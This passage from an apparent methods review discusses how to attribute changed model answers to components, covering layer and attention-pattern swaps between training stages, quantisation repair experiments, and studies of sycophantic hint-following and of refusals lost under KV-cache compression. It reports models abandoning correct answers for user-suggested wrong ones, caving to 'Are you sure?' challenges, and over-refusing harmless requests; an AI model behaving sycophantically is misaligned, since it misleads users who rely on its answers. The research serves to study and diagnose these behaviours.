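All the hybrids produced fluent text, so checking fluency would not have revealed the problem. Laubrock also tested them on factual statements that both versions judged about equally well. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the originals' range, so the swaps don't disrupt every judgement. But the models were well above chance on the factual statements and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can change the order of the scores. Laubrock points out that a better control would be another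 task near chance that fine-tuning had not affected.

Questions that both versions answer correctly serve as a control for the flipped examples. If the hybrid gets one of them wrong, combining the two versions has caused an error that the update didn't. If it gets many of them wrong, its errors on questions that the new version also stopped answering correctly may be part of a general disruption.

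It also helps to exchange the same part in both directions and to repeat the exchange with an unrelated change of the same size. Todd and colleagues used random directions for this second check. Zhou also confirmed that copying a version's activations back into the same version changed nothing, which rules out an error in the copying code but not an incompatibility between the versions.

### Different conclusions from scores and flips

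A score and a count of flips can disagree about whether late layers depend on early ones. In the invented examples below, the new version corrects both answers:

| Early layers | Late layers | Margin on example S | Answer | Margin on example T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | −2.0 | Wrong | −3.0 | Wrong |
| Old | New | −0.5 | Wrong | +0.5 | Right |
| New | Old | −0.5 | Wrong | −2.5 | Wrong |
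| New | New | +1.0 | Right | +4.0 | Right |

On S, the new late layers add 1.5 to the margin whether they follow the old or the new early layers, so *C* is zero. But they correct the answer only after the new early layers, so counting flips would make their effect seem to depend on the early layers. On T, they add 3.5 after the old early layers and 6.5 after the new ones, so *C* is 3.0, but they correct the answer both times. The margins show how the parts combine, and the flips show whether their combined effect was enough to change the answer.

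The early layers can seem to matter more or less depending on how decisions are counted. In Zhou's five instruction-tuned models, the new late layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases after the base model's early layers and in 52.9% after the tuned model's own. The gap was larger for changes that made the tuned model's token the top choice, which occurred in 22.3% of cases after the base model's early layers and 51.3% after the tuned model's own. With the base model's early layers, the late layers still changed many decisions, but often to some other token.

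These were decision changes, since the tuned model's token need not be correct. The other studies also mostly used measures that don't count flips:

| Study | Main measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one | Whether the model would write a different reply |
| Todd and colleagues | Accuracy | Losses and gains that cancel out |
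| Sun and colleagues | Similarity to an internal direction, with accuracy as a final check | Whether a single component's effect changes any reply |
| Wang and colleagues | Character error rate | How many recordings the errors are spread over |
| Zhou | Margin between two tokens, with counts of changed tokens | Whether the new token is correct |
| Laubrock | *d′*, from the log-odds of two answers | A shift of all scores towards the same answer |

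The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the length of the correct transcripts. Suppose a test has 100 recordings of 20 characters each. One version gets a single character wrong in every recording, and another transcribes 95 recordings perfectly but gets every character wrong in the other five. Both have an error rate of 5%, even though the first transcribes no recording perfectly.

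In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer about authorship to more than 95% of the texts. Counting flipped answers could reveal little there, but *d′*, which is calculated from continuous scores, still showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model ranked the texts. Conversely, if an update raised every text's score for "AI" by the same amount, *d′* would stay exactly the same even if many answers flipped.

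For a set of lost examples, the four combinations of early and late layers can be scored both ways. The old version is right on each of these examples and the new version is wrong, so the two hybrids show which half of the update is enough to cause the loss:

| Old early, new late | New early, old late | Which change is enough to cause the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The late layers |
| Right | Wrong | The early layers |
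| Wrong | Wrong | Either one |
| Right | Right | Only both together |

The margins then show how close each hybrid came to the other outcome. If an example in the last row has hybrid margins of 0.1 and 3.0, one half of the model is almost enough to explain the failure, whereas margins of 3.0 and 3.0 suggest that the failure needs both changes. The same layout works for smaller exchanges, such as swapping attention patterns between stages of post-training (described in the next section) or restoring the numerical precision of one part of a compressed model.

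## A full example: misleading hints traced through post-training

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) searches for the attention heads that cause these switches, then follows those heads through post-training, which turns a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) into an assistant.

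They count a flip when the model answers correctly without the hint but picks the hinted wrong option with it. This excludes questions the model gets right only with the hint, and questions where it switches from the right option to a wrong one that the hint didn't name. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions the model gets right without the hint.

The questions came from four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The hint took one of four forms: a suggestion from the user, an invented earlier reply in which the model had picked the wrong option, irrelevant information about that option, or an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues took the option letter with the highest score at the end of the prompt as the model's answer. In 24% of the pairs that used the user's suggestion, the software had dropped the hint and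 the two prompts were identical. Gupta and colleagues excluded these pairs from the flip rates, where each would have counted as a hint that did not change the answer.

The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example replies. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model writes its own answers to tasks such as mathematics problems and is rewarded only if a check finds the answer correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Tulu-3 stages used about a million examples, a million pairs and 10,000 prompts respectively.

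### Chat format and plain text

A few months earlier, the same three researchers and two co-authors had concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that post-training largely creates the tendency to follow hints. They gave base and tuned models the same prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 11 times, and the tuned version flipped 5,953 times.

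The base model had fewer chances to flip because it was right without the hint much less often. It had 3,173 cases where it started with the right answer and then either kept it or took the hint, while the tuned model had 12,686. This explains a factor of four in the difference between their flip counts, but the flip rates also differed, at 0.3% for the base model and 47% for the tuned model.

A model that isn't really answering the questions can also have a low flip rate. Suppose a base model doesn't recognise the chat format as a request for an answer, and its highest-scoring letter is A whatever the question. It will be right whenever the answer is A, and no hint will change its choice. Keeping only the questions that both models get right doesn't solve this, because the remaining questions are ones whose answer is A.

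The later study suggests that something like this happened. In chat format, four of the six base models got only 11–16% of the questions right without a hint, which is less than random guessing would achieve with four options. Gupta and colleagues therefore also gave both versions of each model the questions as plain text ending in an answer marker. The table shows flip rates on the questions that both versions got right without the hint:

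| Model | Questions (chat) | Base | Tuned | Questions (plain text) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37 | 0% | 62% | 93 | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51 | 2% | 37% | 207 | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 0% | 48% | 173 | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31 | 19% | 77% | 142 | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 | 46% | 14% | 254 | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 20% | 15% | 294 | 25% | 8% |

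In chat format, tuning seems to make the first four models follow hints much more. In plain text, the increase disappears in Gemma-2-2B and reverses in Gemma-2-9B and Llama. Only OLMo-2 still shows an increase, and the evidence for it is weak. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.04 when the highest-scoring letter counts as the model's answer, but *p* = 0.21 when the answer comes from the text the model writes.

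The two formats differed in both the chat template and the answer marker, which appeared only at the end of the plain text. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the template and the marker by testing 13 checkpoints in both formats and always beginning the reply with "Answer:". With that cue in place, the template neither created nor removed hint-following. The missing marker may therefore explain the base models' behaviour in chat format better than the template does.

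Tuned models flipped less often because the right answer started with a larger lead over the hinted option, not because hints affected them less. Yao and colleagues measured this starting lead and how much a hint reduced it. Post-training made the typical lead between 2 and 20 times larger, but hints reduced it by at least about as much in tuned models as in base models.

### The heads that carry a hint

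To find the components involved, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching at the last token of the prompt, with activations donated from the run without the hint. They tested every head in a band of middle layers, selected the eight that reversed the most flips, and patched all eight at once on another 151 to 156 flips per model.

The eight heads reversed 92% of these flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B the effect was spread more widely, and the best eight heads reversed only 44%.

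In Llama, two out of every ten test flips had also been used to select the heads. This overlap can't explain much of the result, because even if the patch reversed all of the reused flips, it must still have reversed 90% of the rest. In all these models, a test flip could also share its question with a flip used for selection under another type of hint.

Gupta and colleagues also selected heads using three types of hint and tested them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81–98% of the new flips in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B. Each test had 32 to 40 flips. This is good evidence that the four types of hint work largely through the same heads.

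It is less clear whether these heads are specific to hints. A head that passes on the model's chosen letter, whatever it is, would also restore the right answer when patched with its value from a correct run. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with heads that earlier studies found to select answer letters. Random heads are a weak control for this, since most heads don't carry the chosen letter. Patching the same eight heads in examples that flipped for another reason, such as a reworded question, would be a better control.

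The same problem affects their description of how the heads work. They call a head a reader if its strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the hinted option, and a writer if patching it reverses many flips even though the head mostly attends elsewhere. But readers also attend to a letter when the model is about to choose it. With no hint in the prompt, the readers' strongest attention fell on the letter in question in 22–47% of cases where the model picked it anyway, and in 4% of cases where the model answered correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which they tested the route from readers to writers, the writers also passed on the effects of three randomly chosen heads.

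### Testing whether post-training built these heads

If post-training had built hint-following into the heads' own weights, restoring the old weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three reader heads and three writer heads into the Tulu-3 checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. They tested the checkpoint before and after the copy on 400 questions on which Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had flipped. It chose the hinted option 80% of the time before and 81–82% after. The base model did so only 21% of the time on a similar set in chat format, so the copy did not bring the checkpoint's behaviour any closer to the base model's.

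A copy that changes nothing might just be a procedure that doesn't work. As a positive control, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the tuned model into the base model:

| Weights in the base model | Chose the hinted option | Right without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| All its own | 21% | 3% |
| Tuned MLP blocks in the first two layers | 57% | 22% |
| Tuned layers 0 to 11 | 90% | 72% |
| *Tuned model, for comparison* | *80%* | *74%* |

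Copying weights can therefore change this behaviour. However, the control copied far more weights than the test did, and in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that the test could have detected a small contribution from the six heads. It does suggest where the difference is, because copying the tuned model's early layers into the base model is enough to make it answer in chat format, and once it answers, it follows hints.

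A small amount of training has the same effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading hints. In chat format, the model then chose the hinted option 86–94% of the time. Even 200 examples about computer code raised the figure to 81–91%. Patching the eight heads from Meta's tuned Llama reversed 54–73% of the flips after the ordinary examples and 37–58% after the code examples.

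The heads also influence the base model's answers, with its weights unchanged. Placing eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question made the model answer more questions and follow more hints. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the 122 resulting flips, compared with at most 7% for random heads. Nearly all of this effect came from the writers.

Of the 41 items that the base model got right after either version of these exchanges, it flipped on 19 when the exchanges had chat roles and on none when the same text appeared without roles. Those 41 items came from only 11 questions, and Gupta and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison.

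A separate study supports the claim that the heads come from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, using the same phrasing. The ten strongest late heads had nearly identical average effects in the two models, 0.117 in one and 0.118 in the other.

### Swapping attention patterns between stages

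Gupta and colleagues studied the last stage of training by measuring how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. They compared five DPO checkpoints with the final models trained from them, on up to four sets of questions each. The hint's effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing. With mild hints, it grew by about 7.5 percentage points in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Only four of the 13 tests had decision rules that the researchers fixed before collecting the data.

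A drop in the typical lead of their answers is unlikely to explain why the final models were easier to influence. Yao and colleagues found that, in the same two pairs of checkpoints, this lead stayed the same in Tulu-3 and grew in OLMo-2.

Gupta and colleagues then exchanged attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints of these two models. An attention pattern specifies how much each token reads from each earlier one. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, then reran one with the other's patterns for every head and position in the six middle layers just below the first reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3 and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2). The rerun checkpoint kept its own weights for everything else.

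If *S* is the average effect of the hint, the share of the difference between the stages that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{recipient after swap}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose a hint raises the wrong option's probability by 30 points in the DPO checkpoint and 36 points in the final one. If the increase in the DPO checkpoint is 34 points when it uses the final checkpoint's patterns, then *M* is 4/6, or 0.67.

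On questions with a user's suggestion, *M* was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu-3, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2. On prompts without a hint, the swaps didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. Giving a checkpoint its own patterns reproduced its original scores, as it should.

These shares describe a small difference measured on few questions, 57 for Tulu-3 and 54 for OLMo-2. In a related test with similar questions, the stages differed by only about 6 points of probability, so a 70% share would be about 4 points. An *M* of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the swap reversed 70% of the flips.

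### The controls that failed

Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its response to hints. Gupta and colleagues therefore required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set. Control sets could not include the middle layers or the readers' layers. Tulu-3 failed this test because two of its random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the middle layers.

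Both sets included layer 17, which contains Tulu-3's main writer head. Gupta and colleagues then ran a second set of controls, with a new rule that also excluded this layer:

| Patterns swapped | *M* in Tulu-3 (two directions) | *M* in OLMo-2 (two directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Three readers' layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Layer 17 | 0.68, 0.64 | Already among the middle layers |
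| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | Already among the middle layers |
| 20 random sets of six other layers | All between −0.3 and 0.3 | All between −0.3 and 0.3 |

The new controls make it very unlikely that any six layers would have the same effect. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 in the first results and tested it on the same questions. They also excluded the middle, reader and writer layers from the random sets, which therefore came mostly from the early and late parts of the network. The evidence therefore supports the role of a region in the middle of Tulu-3 that includes layer 17, but not specifically the six layers that the researchers chose beforehand.

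The separate values in Tulu-3 add up to about 1.4, but the joint swap moved less than 0.9. This would happen if layer 17 mostly passes on changes from the layers below it. Like any patched activation, the donor's attention patterns also depend on its earlier layers, so the swap doesn't show which weights reinforcement learning changed.

The swap also worked with two types of hint that Gupta and colleagues had not used to find the heads. Three of the four combinations of model and hint had a measurable difference between stages, and *M* ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in those three. A control again broke the original rule, reaching 0.47 against a limit of 0.3. The researchers then ran more controls under a looser rule, which required 90% of the results to stay below 0.3, and 45 of 48 did.

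The Tulu-3 results don't fit the simple explanation that reinforcement learning makes the readers attend more to the hint. Swapping the readers' layers moved behaviour in the wrong direction, and adjusting the readers' attention to match the other checkpoint had no useful effect. In OLMo-2, the same attention adjustment shifted behaviour by a little over a third of the difference between the checkpoints.

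The study did not meet thirteen of its rules, and Gupta and colleagues list them all. They kept the rules in a project log without external timestamps, so readers have to trust them about the dates.

### Larger models, other recipes and free-form answers

Tulu-3-70B was the exception among the 13 tests. The hint's effect changed by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2. Relative to the size of the weights, the last stage of training changed the 70-billion-parameter model 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the test had little to detect, and its result doesn't show that larger models are immune.

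The two families are also less independent than they appear, because *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes OLMo-2's post-training as an adaptation of the Tulu-3 recipe. Other recipes can give different results. Meta trained its own assistant from the same Llama base as Tulu-3-8B, and hints affected it about 15 points less than they affected the final Tulu-3 model. Each released pair of checkpoints comes from a single training run, and a repeat might give different results.

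The heads matter much less when the model answers in its own words. Gupta and colleagues used open trivia questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of 154 flips, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set.

A hint in the prompt is also different from an objection after the model has answered. When Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could test mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model gave in more often than its base. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the heads that carry hints contributed to this behaviour too. Patching them restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama, the latter below their threshold of 50%. So heads that exist before post-training can contribute to a behaviour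 that mostly appears afterwards.

Most of these results concern the first letter of an immediate answer. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, its flip rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic and from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

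## Restoring parts of a compressed model

Compression is a convenient test case for tracing flips to components, because the developer still has the original model and knows what the compression did to each part. Every compressed layer is an approximation of one original layer. A researcher can therefore return one part to full precision, leave the rest compressed, and see which answers come back:

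1. Run the original and compressed models on the same inputs and list the examples whose outcomes differ.
2. Return one part of the compressed model to full precision, such as a layer or every operation of one type.
3. Rerun the examples that changed, along with a sample of those that didn't.
4. Compress that part again and repeat the test with the next one.

There are two ways to score the result. One is the recovery rate, here covering gained as well as lost examples. Alternatively, the researcher can measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back. If *A* is accuracy, restoring part *c* closes this share of the gap:

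$$G_c = \frac{A_{c\text{ restored}} - A_{\text{compressed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{compressed}}}$$

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose compression loses 60 answers and gains 50, which makes 110 flips and a gap of 10 answers. Restoring one part might bring back 10 lost answers and change nothing else, which closes the whole gap but repairs only 9% of the flips. Restoring another part might bring back 50 lost answers and undo all 50 gains, which repairs 91% of the flips but leaves the gap at 10.

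### Changed decisions in converted image classifiers

Before running a model on a phone or server, developers often pass it through a converter, which rewrites it for the target software and may store its numbers in 8 bits. In the preprint *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested four converters on four image classifiers and a text sentiment model. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision of the original model. Repeating the original run or changing its batch size changed no decisions either, so the noise floor was zero.

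On 7,854 images, an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 made with the converter ONNX Runtime corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop lay within the 1-point margin that Rane had set for equivalence.

Those 216 flips are 2.75% of the images, but the converted model changed its decision on 4.07%, or about 320. The other 104 or so moved from one wrong label to another. Rane calls all 320 "flips", so a reader who took the term to mean a change in correctness would overestimate the number of such changes by almost half.

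Most of the changed decisions were near ties, as expected from the earlier discussion of margins. In a typical case from another converter, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the 8-bit version reversed their order. In random pairs of one ResNet-50 image whose decision changed and one whose decision didn't, the first had the smaller original margin 90–97% of the time, depending on the converter.

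The margin was a worse guide for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two small classifiers that lost a lot of accuracy in every 8-bit conversion. One converter changed 98% of EfficientNet's decisions, including many that the original model had made with high confidence. Before the main runs, Rane predicted that the margin would work well for every converter and model, and reports that this prediction failed.

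### Restoring one type of operation

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the converter must set the range they cover. ONNX Runtime did this by running the model on a calibration set of 256 images and recording the smallest and largest output of each operation. If an operation's outputs run from 0 to 5.1, the available values are 0.02 apart. If another set of images produces a maximum of 6.12, the values are 0.024 apart, and most outputs round to slightly different numbers.

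Rane built two versions of each model, each from a separate calibration set. The two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the images, almost as often as the main version disagreed with the original. Many of the changed decisions therefore depended on which images were in the calibration set.

If restoring an operation repairs 40% of the changed decisions, the repaired decisions may have been near ties that any new rounding would have changed back. Rane measured this effect by replacing the calibration set, restoring nothing, and counting how many changed decisions returned to the original. This share is the null for a restoration test, the repair rate to expect from a change to the model that restores no precision.

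The restoration test used up to 600 changed images for each classifier and an equal number of unchanged ones. Rane restored full precision to one type of operation at a time, such as all the convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image.

| Model | Repaired by restoring everything | Best single type | Repaired by that type | Repaired by a new calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (a transformer) | 95.7% | Addition | 55% | 46% |
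| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | Addition | 61% | 41% |
| MobileNetV3 | 99.0% | Multiplication | 61% | 31% |
| EfficientNet | 99.5% | Convolution | 49% | 10% |

Restoring everything is a check on the method, much like patching the whole running state within one model. It repaired nearly all the changes and caused new ones in at most 0.5% of the unchanged images.

Restoring a single type of operation repaired at most 61%. In DeiT, restoring the best type, addition, did only slightly better than using a new calibration set, and Rane concludes that the causes are spread over the whole model. The small advantage may be partly due to selection, because addition was the best of several types tested, while only one new calibration set was tested.

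In ResNet-50, restoring the additions, which add each block's output to the running sum, repaired about 195 of the 320 changed decisions. The new calibration set repaired about 131, so the additions seem to matter more than chance would explain. But they can't account for all the changes, and restoring only the convolutions also repaired about half.

EfficientNet has the largest gap between the last two columns, but this is weak evidence for a local cause. Its 8-bit version changed 73% of all decisions, and a new calibration set produced another badly damaged model. That model had little chance of returning to the original answers, so the null is easy to beat.

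Using a new calibration set also leaves the model's rounding error about the same, whereas restoring any operation reduces it. A stricter control would restore a random mixture of operations that removes the same amount of error. If that mixture repaired as many decisions as restoring the additions did, the amount of precision restored would matter more than which operations were restored.

Rane found that restoring the sigmoid operation in EfficientNet also changed about half of the decisions that compression had not changed. The other operations still used ranges calibrated for a fully compressed model, so the partly restored model could make new errors.

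Even if a restoration alters only a small share of the decisions that compression left unchanged, these new changes can outnumber the repairs, because unchanged examples are usually far more common. ResNet-50 had about 7,534 unchanged images. If restoring the additions repaired 195 decisions but altered 3% of the unchanged ones, it would cause about 226 new changes. A researcher who tests equal numbers of changed and unchanged images can easily miss this unless they scale the results back up to the full set.

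Rane labels the restoration test exploratory because it was not among the three claims registered in advance. The result is best treated as a reason to run a confirmatory test on new images and with more than two calibration sets.

### Counting the layers that a repair needs

Language models can be tested for damage on many more questions, and researchers often want to know which layers to protect. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, also a preprint, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) rounded the weights of nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. They then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured the average score on 22 tasks with 200 questions each. They used 8 bits as the restored state because compressing to 8 bits barely changed the scores.

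Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 0.456 with 4-bit weights and 0.561 with 8-bit weights. Raising only its second layer to 8 bits recovered 43.7% of that gap, or about 0.046.

Testing every layer this way is slow, so Hu and Ramachandran tried three cheaper ways to predict where the damage was:

- *Changes in attention heads.* They measured how much each task's pattern of head activity shifted after compression. Tasks with larger shifts did lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38 over 198 combinations of task and model. The correlation fell to 0.05 after they controlled for the model and the kind of task.
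- *Activation patching.* Patching suggested that predictions depended most on the MLP blocks in the first and last layers. Raising both layers to 8 bits recovered 55.5% of the gap in Mistral-7B, but no more than 13% in six of the nine models.
- *Weight statistics.* The spread of the weights pointed to the right layer in three Llama models. In Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, protecting the two layers it selected recovered nothing.

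None of the three worked across model families. The evidence against the first is less direct because that test compared tasks rather than layers. It found that a large shift in a task's heads doesn't predict a large loss on that task, but not whether protecting the layers that shifted most would help.

Hu and Ramachandran then ranked the layers by how much of the gap each recovered when restored alone, and restored them cumulatively in that order. On average, it took 20% of the layers to recover 50% of the gap, 49% to recover 75%, and 73% to recover 90%. In a 32-layer model, that would be about 6, 16 and 23 layers. If every layer contributed equally, recovering 75% of the gap would take 75% of the layers rather than 49%, so the damage is widespread but uneven.

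Qwen3-8B was the exception, as restoring its best three layers out of 36 recovered essentially the whole gap. The best layer alone recovered 39.7%, and the best two together recovered 88.2%. The separate effects of any two layers add up to at most 79.4%, so restoring the best two together recovered somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects, although sampling noise could explain part of the difference. Qwen3-8B also lost the most from compression, falling from 0.411 to 0.171, so its damage may be unusual in kind as well as location.

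The average curve has two biases that work in opposite directions. The researchers ranked the layers and measured recovery on the same questions, which favours layers that did well by luck and makes the damage look more concentrated. But in the smallest models, the ranking is unreliable, which puts some important layers late in the order and makes the damage look more spread out. The best layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B raised the score by only about 0.006, while scores that should have been nearly equal differed by up to 0.005.

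Hu and Ramachandran also asked whether protecting selected layers is a good use of extra memory. In their basic 4-bit scheme, all the weights in a row share one scale, which sets the spacing between the values they can be rounded to. Giving each group of 128 weights its own scale uses 0.146 more bits per weight. In the eight models where they could test it, this recovered 33–79% of the gap, which was 21 to 52 percentage points more than using the same number of extra bits on the best layers. Even in Qwen3-8B, it recovered 77%, while protecting layers recovered 55% because the extra bits were enough for only about 1.3 of the three layers that mattered.

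### Why repair may not pay where the model computes

Activation patching can correctly find a component that the answer depends on, yet restoring that component's precision may achieve little. The benefit depends both on how sensitive the answer is to the component's output and on how much error compression introduced there. For small errors, the change in the margin is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_c s_c\,\varepsilon_c$$

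where $s_c$ is the sensitivity of the margin to component *c* and $\varepsilon_c$ is the error in its output. In this invented example, patching would rank A first, but restoring B would do four times as much good:

| Component | Sensitivity | Error from compression | Damage to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Patching between ordinary prompts mainly shows where the model is sensitive, and weight statistics mainly show how large the error is, so either can fail when used alone. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the best three layers removed only about 7% of the total weight error but recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, presumably because the model was very sensitive to errors in those layers. Some compression methods estimate this sensitivity from second derivatives, but Hu and Ramachandran did not test them.

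As in exchanges between model versions, copying in a layer's original activations also undoes errors from earlier layers, while restoring its weights does not. This may be one reason patching activations can make compression damage look more concentrated. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), another preprint, describes tests on models with quantised activations instead of weights. The researchers copied in the full-precision outputs of attention heads and measured the log-probability of the target answer in retrieval tasks. In every model, a few dozen heads accounted for most of the damage. This is compatible with the finding that repairs can take half the layers, because the tests differ in what they compressed and restored, and in their tasks.

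In one compressed version of Qwen3-1.7B, restoring the top 30 heads closed 178% of the gap, making the target answer more probable than it had been before compression. Part of this effect must come from combining original heads with a compressed model, as with some hybrids of two training stages.

### What individual answers would add

Hu and Ramachandran measured average scores, so their results leave open whether each wrong answer depends on many layers. Suppose compression causes 100 losses in a model with four layers, and there are no gains. The losses could arise in either of these ways:

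- Each layer is responsible for a different 25 losses, and restoring that layer repairs them.
- Errors from all four layers add up in every question. Restoring any one layer repairs 25 near ties, another 25 questions need any two layers, 25 need any three, and the last 25 need all four.

In both cases, restoring one, two, three or four layers repairs an average of 25, 50, 75 or 100 questions, even though every loss has a single local cause in one case and most have several causes in the other. Hu and Ramachandran found in five models that restoring a pair of layers recovered between 91% and 110% of the sum of their separate effects. Both invented cases would also fall within that range.

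The list of repaired questions would help show whether the losses have different local causes. They do if restoring layer 1 repairs different questions from restoring layer 2. If both repair the same questions, those questions probably just need less error from anywhere in the model. The list would also show how many answers each restoration broke and how many accidental gains it undid, which the average combines into one number.

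### Refusals under a compressed cache

In the preprint *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) counted individual outcomes layer by layer. They asked whether compressing a language model's KV cache makes the model comply with harmful requests that it previously refused. The cache stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, so the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. Compressing the cache saves memory and doesn't change the weights.

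Their main layer scan is the reverse of a restoration test. They compressed one layer's cache to 3 bits and kept all the others at 16. In Qwen-2.5-7B, compressing only the first layer (layer 0) turned 68.8% of the refusals into compliance. A restoration test also implicated layer 0. Compressing every layer except layer 0, which amounts to restoring it, reduced the share from 83.3% to 33.3%.

The percentages come from a set of only 63 prompts, and they count only prompts that the uncompressed model refused. This leaves between 34 and 51 prompts for each of the five models that Xu and colleagues checked again on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests:

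| Model | Most sensitive layer in the small set | Refusals lost in the small set | Refusals lost on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 33 of 48 (68.8%) | 82.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 16 of 48 (33.3%) | 17.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 10 of 51 (19.6%) | 3.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 8 of 34 (23.5%) | 5.9% at most, in any layer |

Only Qwen's result is large in both sets. LLaMA's most sensitive layer stayed the same, but its effect shrank to about a sixth of its size in the small set. In that set, its effect exceeded the next layer's by only three prompts, and the 95% interval for its 19.6% effect runs from about 11% to 32%. Picking the layer with the largest effect out of 32 also tends to exaggerate that effect.

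Xu and colleagues describe Yi as broadly distributed because 33 of its 48 layers each lost more than 10% of refusals. With only 34 refusals in the small prompt set, losing four is enough to pass that threshold. The result doesn't carry over to AdvBench, where no layer passed the threshold. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the small set includes attempts to trick the model and requests for private information, while AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests.

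The measure also leaves out changes in the other direction. When the researchers compressed Mistral's whole cache to 4 bits, the model complied with 50 of the 328 AdvBench requests it had previously refused, a loss of 15.2%. But its total refusals fell only to 322, so it must have started refusing about 44 requests it had previously answered. The lost refusals matter for safety, but the near balance between the two changes suggests that compression disturbed many decisions without pushing them strongly towards compliance.

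Restoring the right layers did help Qwen on the larger set. With the whole cache at 4 bits, it lost 90.3% of its AdvBench refusals, and keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9%. Protecting two layers chosen by their attention patterns left the loss at 88.9%, another case where a predictor that needs little compute failed to identify the right layers.

Qwen's first two layers seem to be needed for much more than refusing, so it would still be a mistake to call them the site of refusal. The same compression raised Qwen's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 6.5 to about 45,000. It also made Qwen refuse 97.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.8%.

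Restoring more layers did not always bring a model closer to the original. With Mistral's whole cache at 3 bits, 23 of 38 refusals became compliance, and returning the first three layers to 16 bits raised the number to 34. Xu and colleagues attribute a smaller reversal in Qwen to interference where precise and compressed layers meet. The scoring may also contribute, because the human raters who checked the automatic labels were told to count nonsense as a refusal. A heavily damaged Mistral may have written nonsense that counted as a refusal, then become coherent enough to comply once some layers were restored. Reading the 11 or more replies that changed would help decide between these explanations.

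## Testing components on examples chosen because they flipped

Most of the tests described so far start with a list of flipped examples and check how many an intervention reverses. Examples are on the list only because their outcomes changed, so even an intervention that does nothing useful can reverse many of them.

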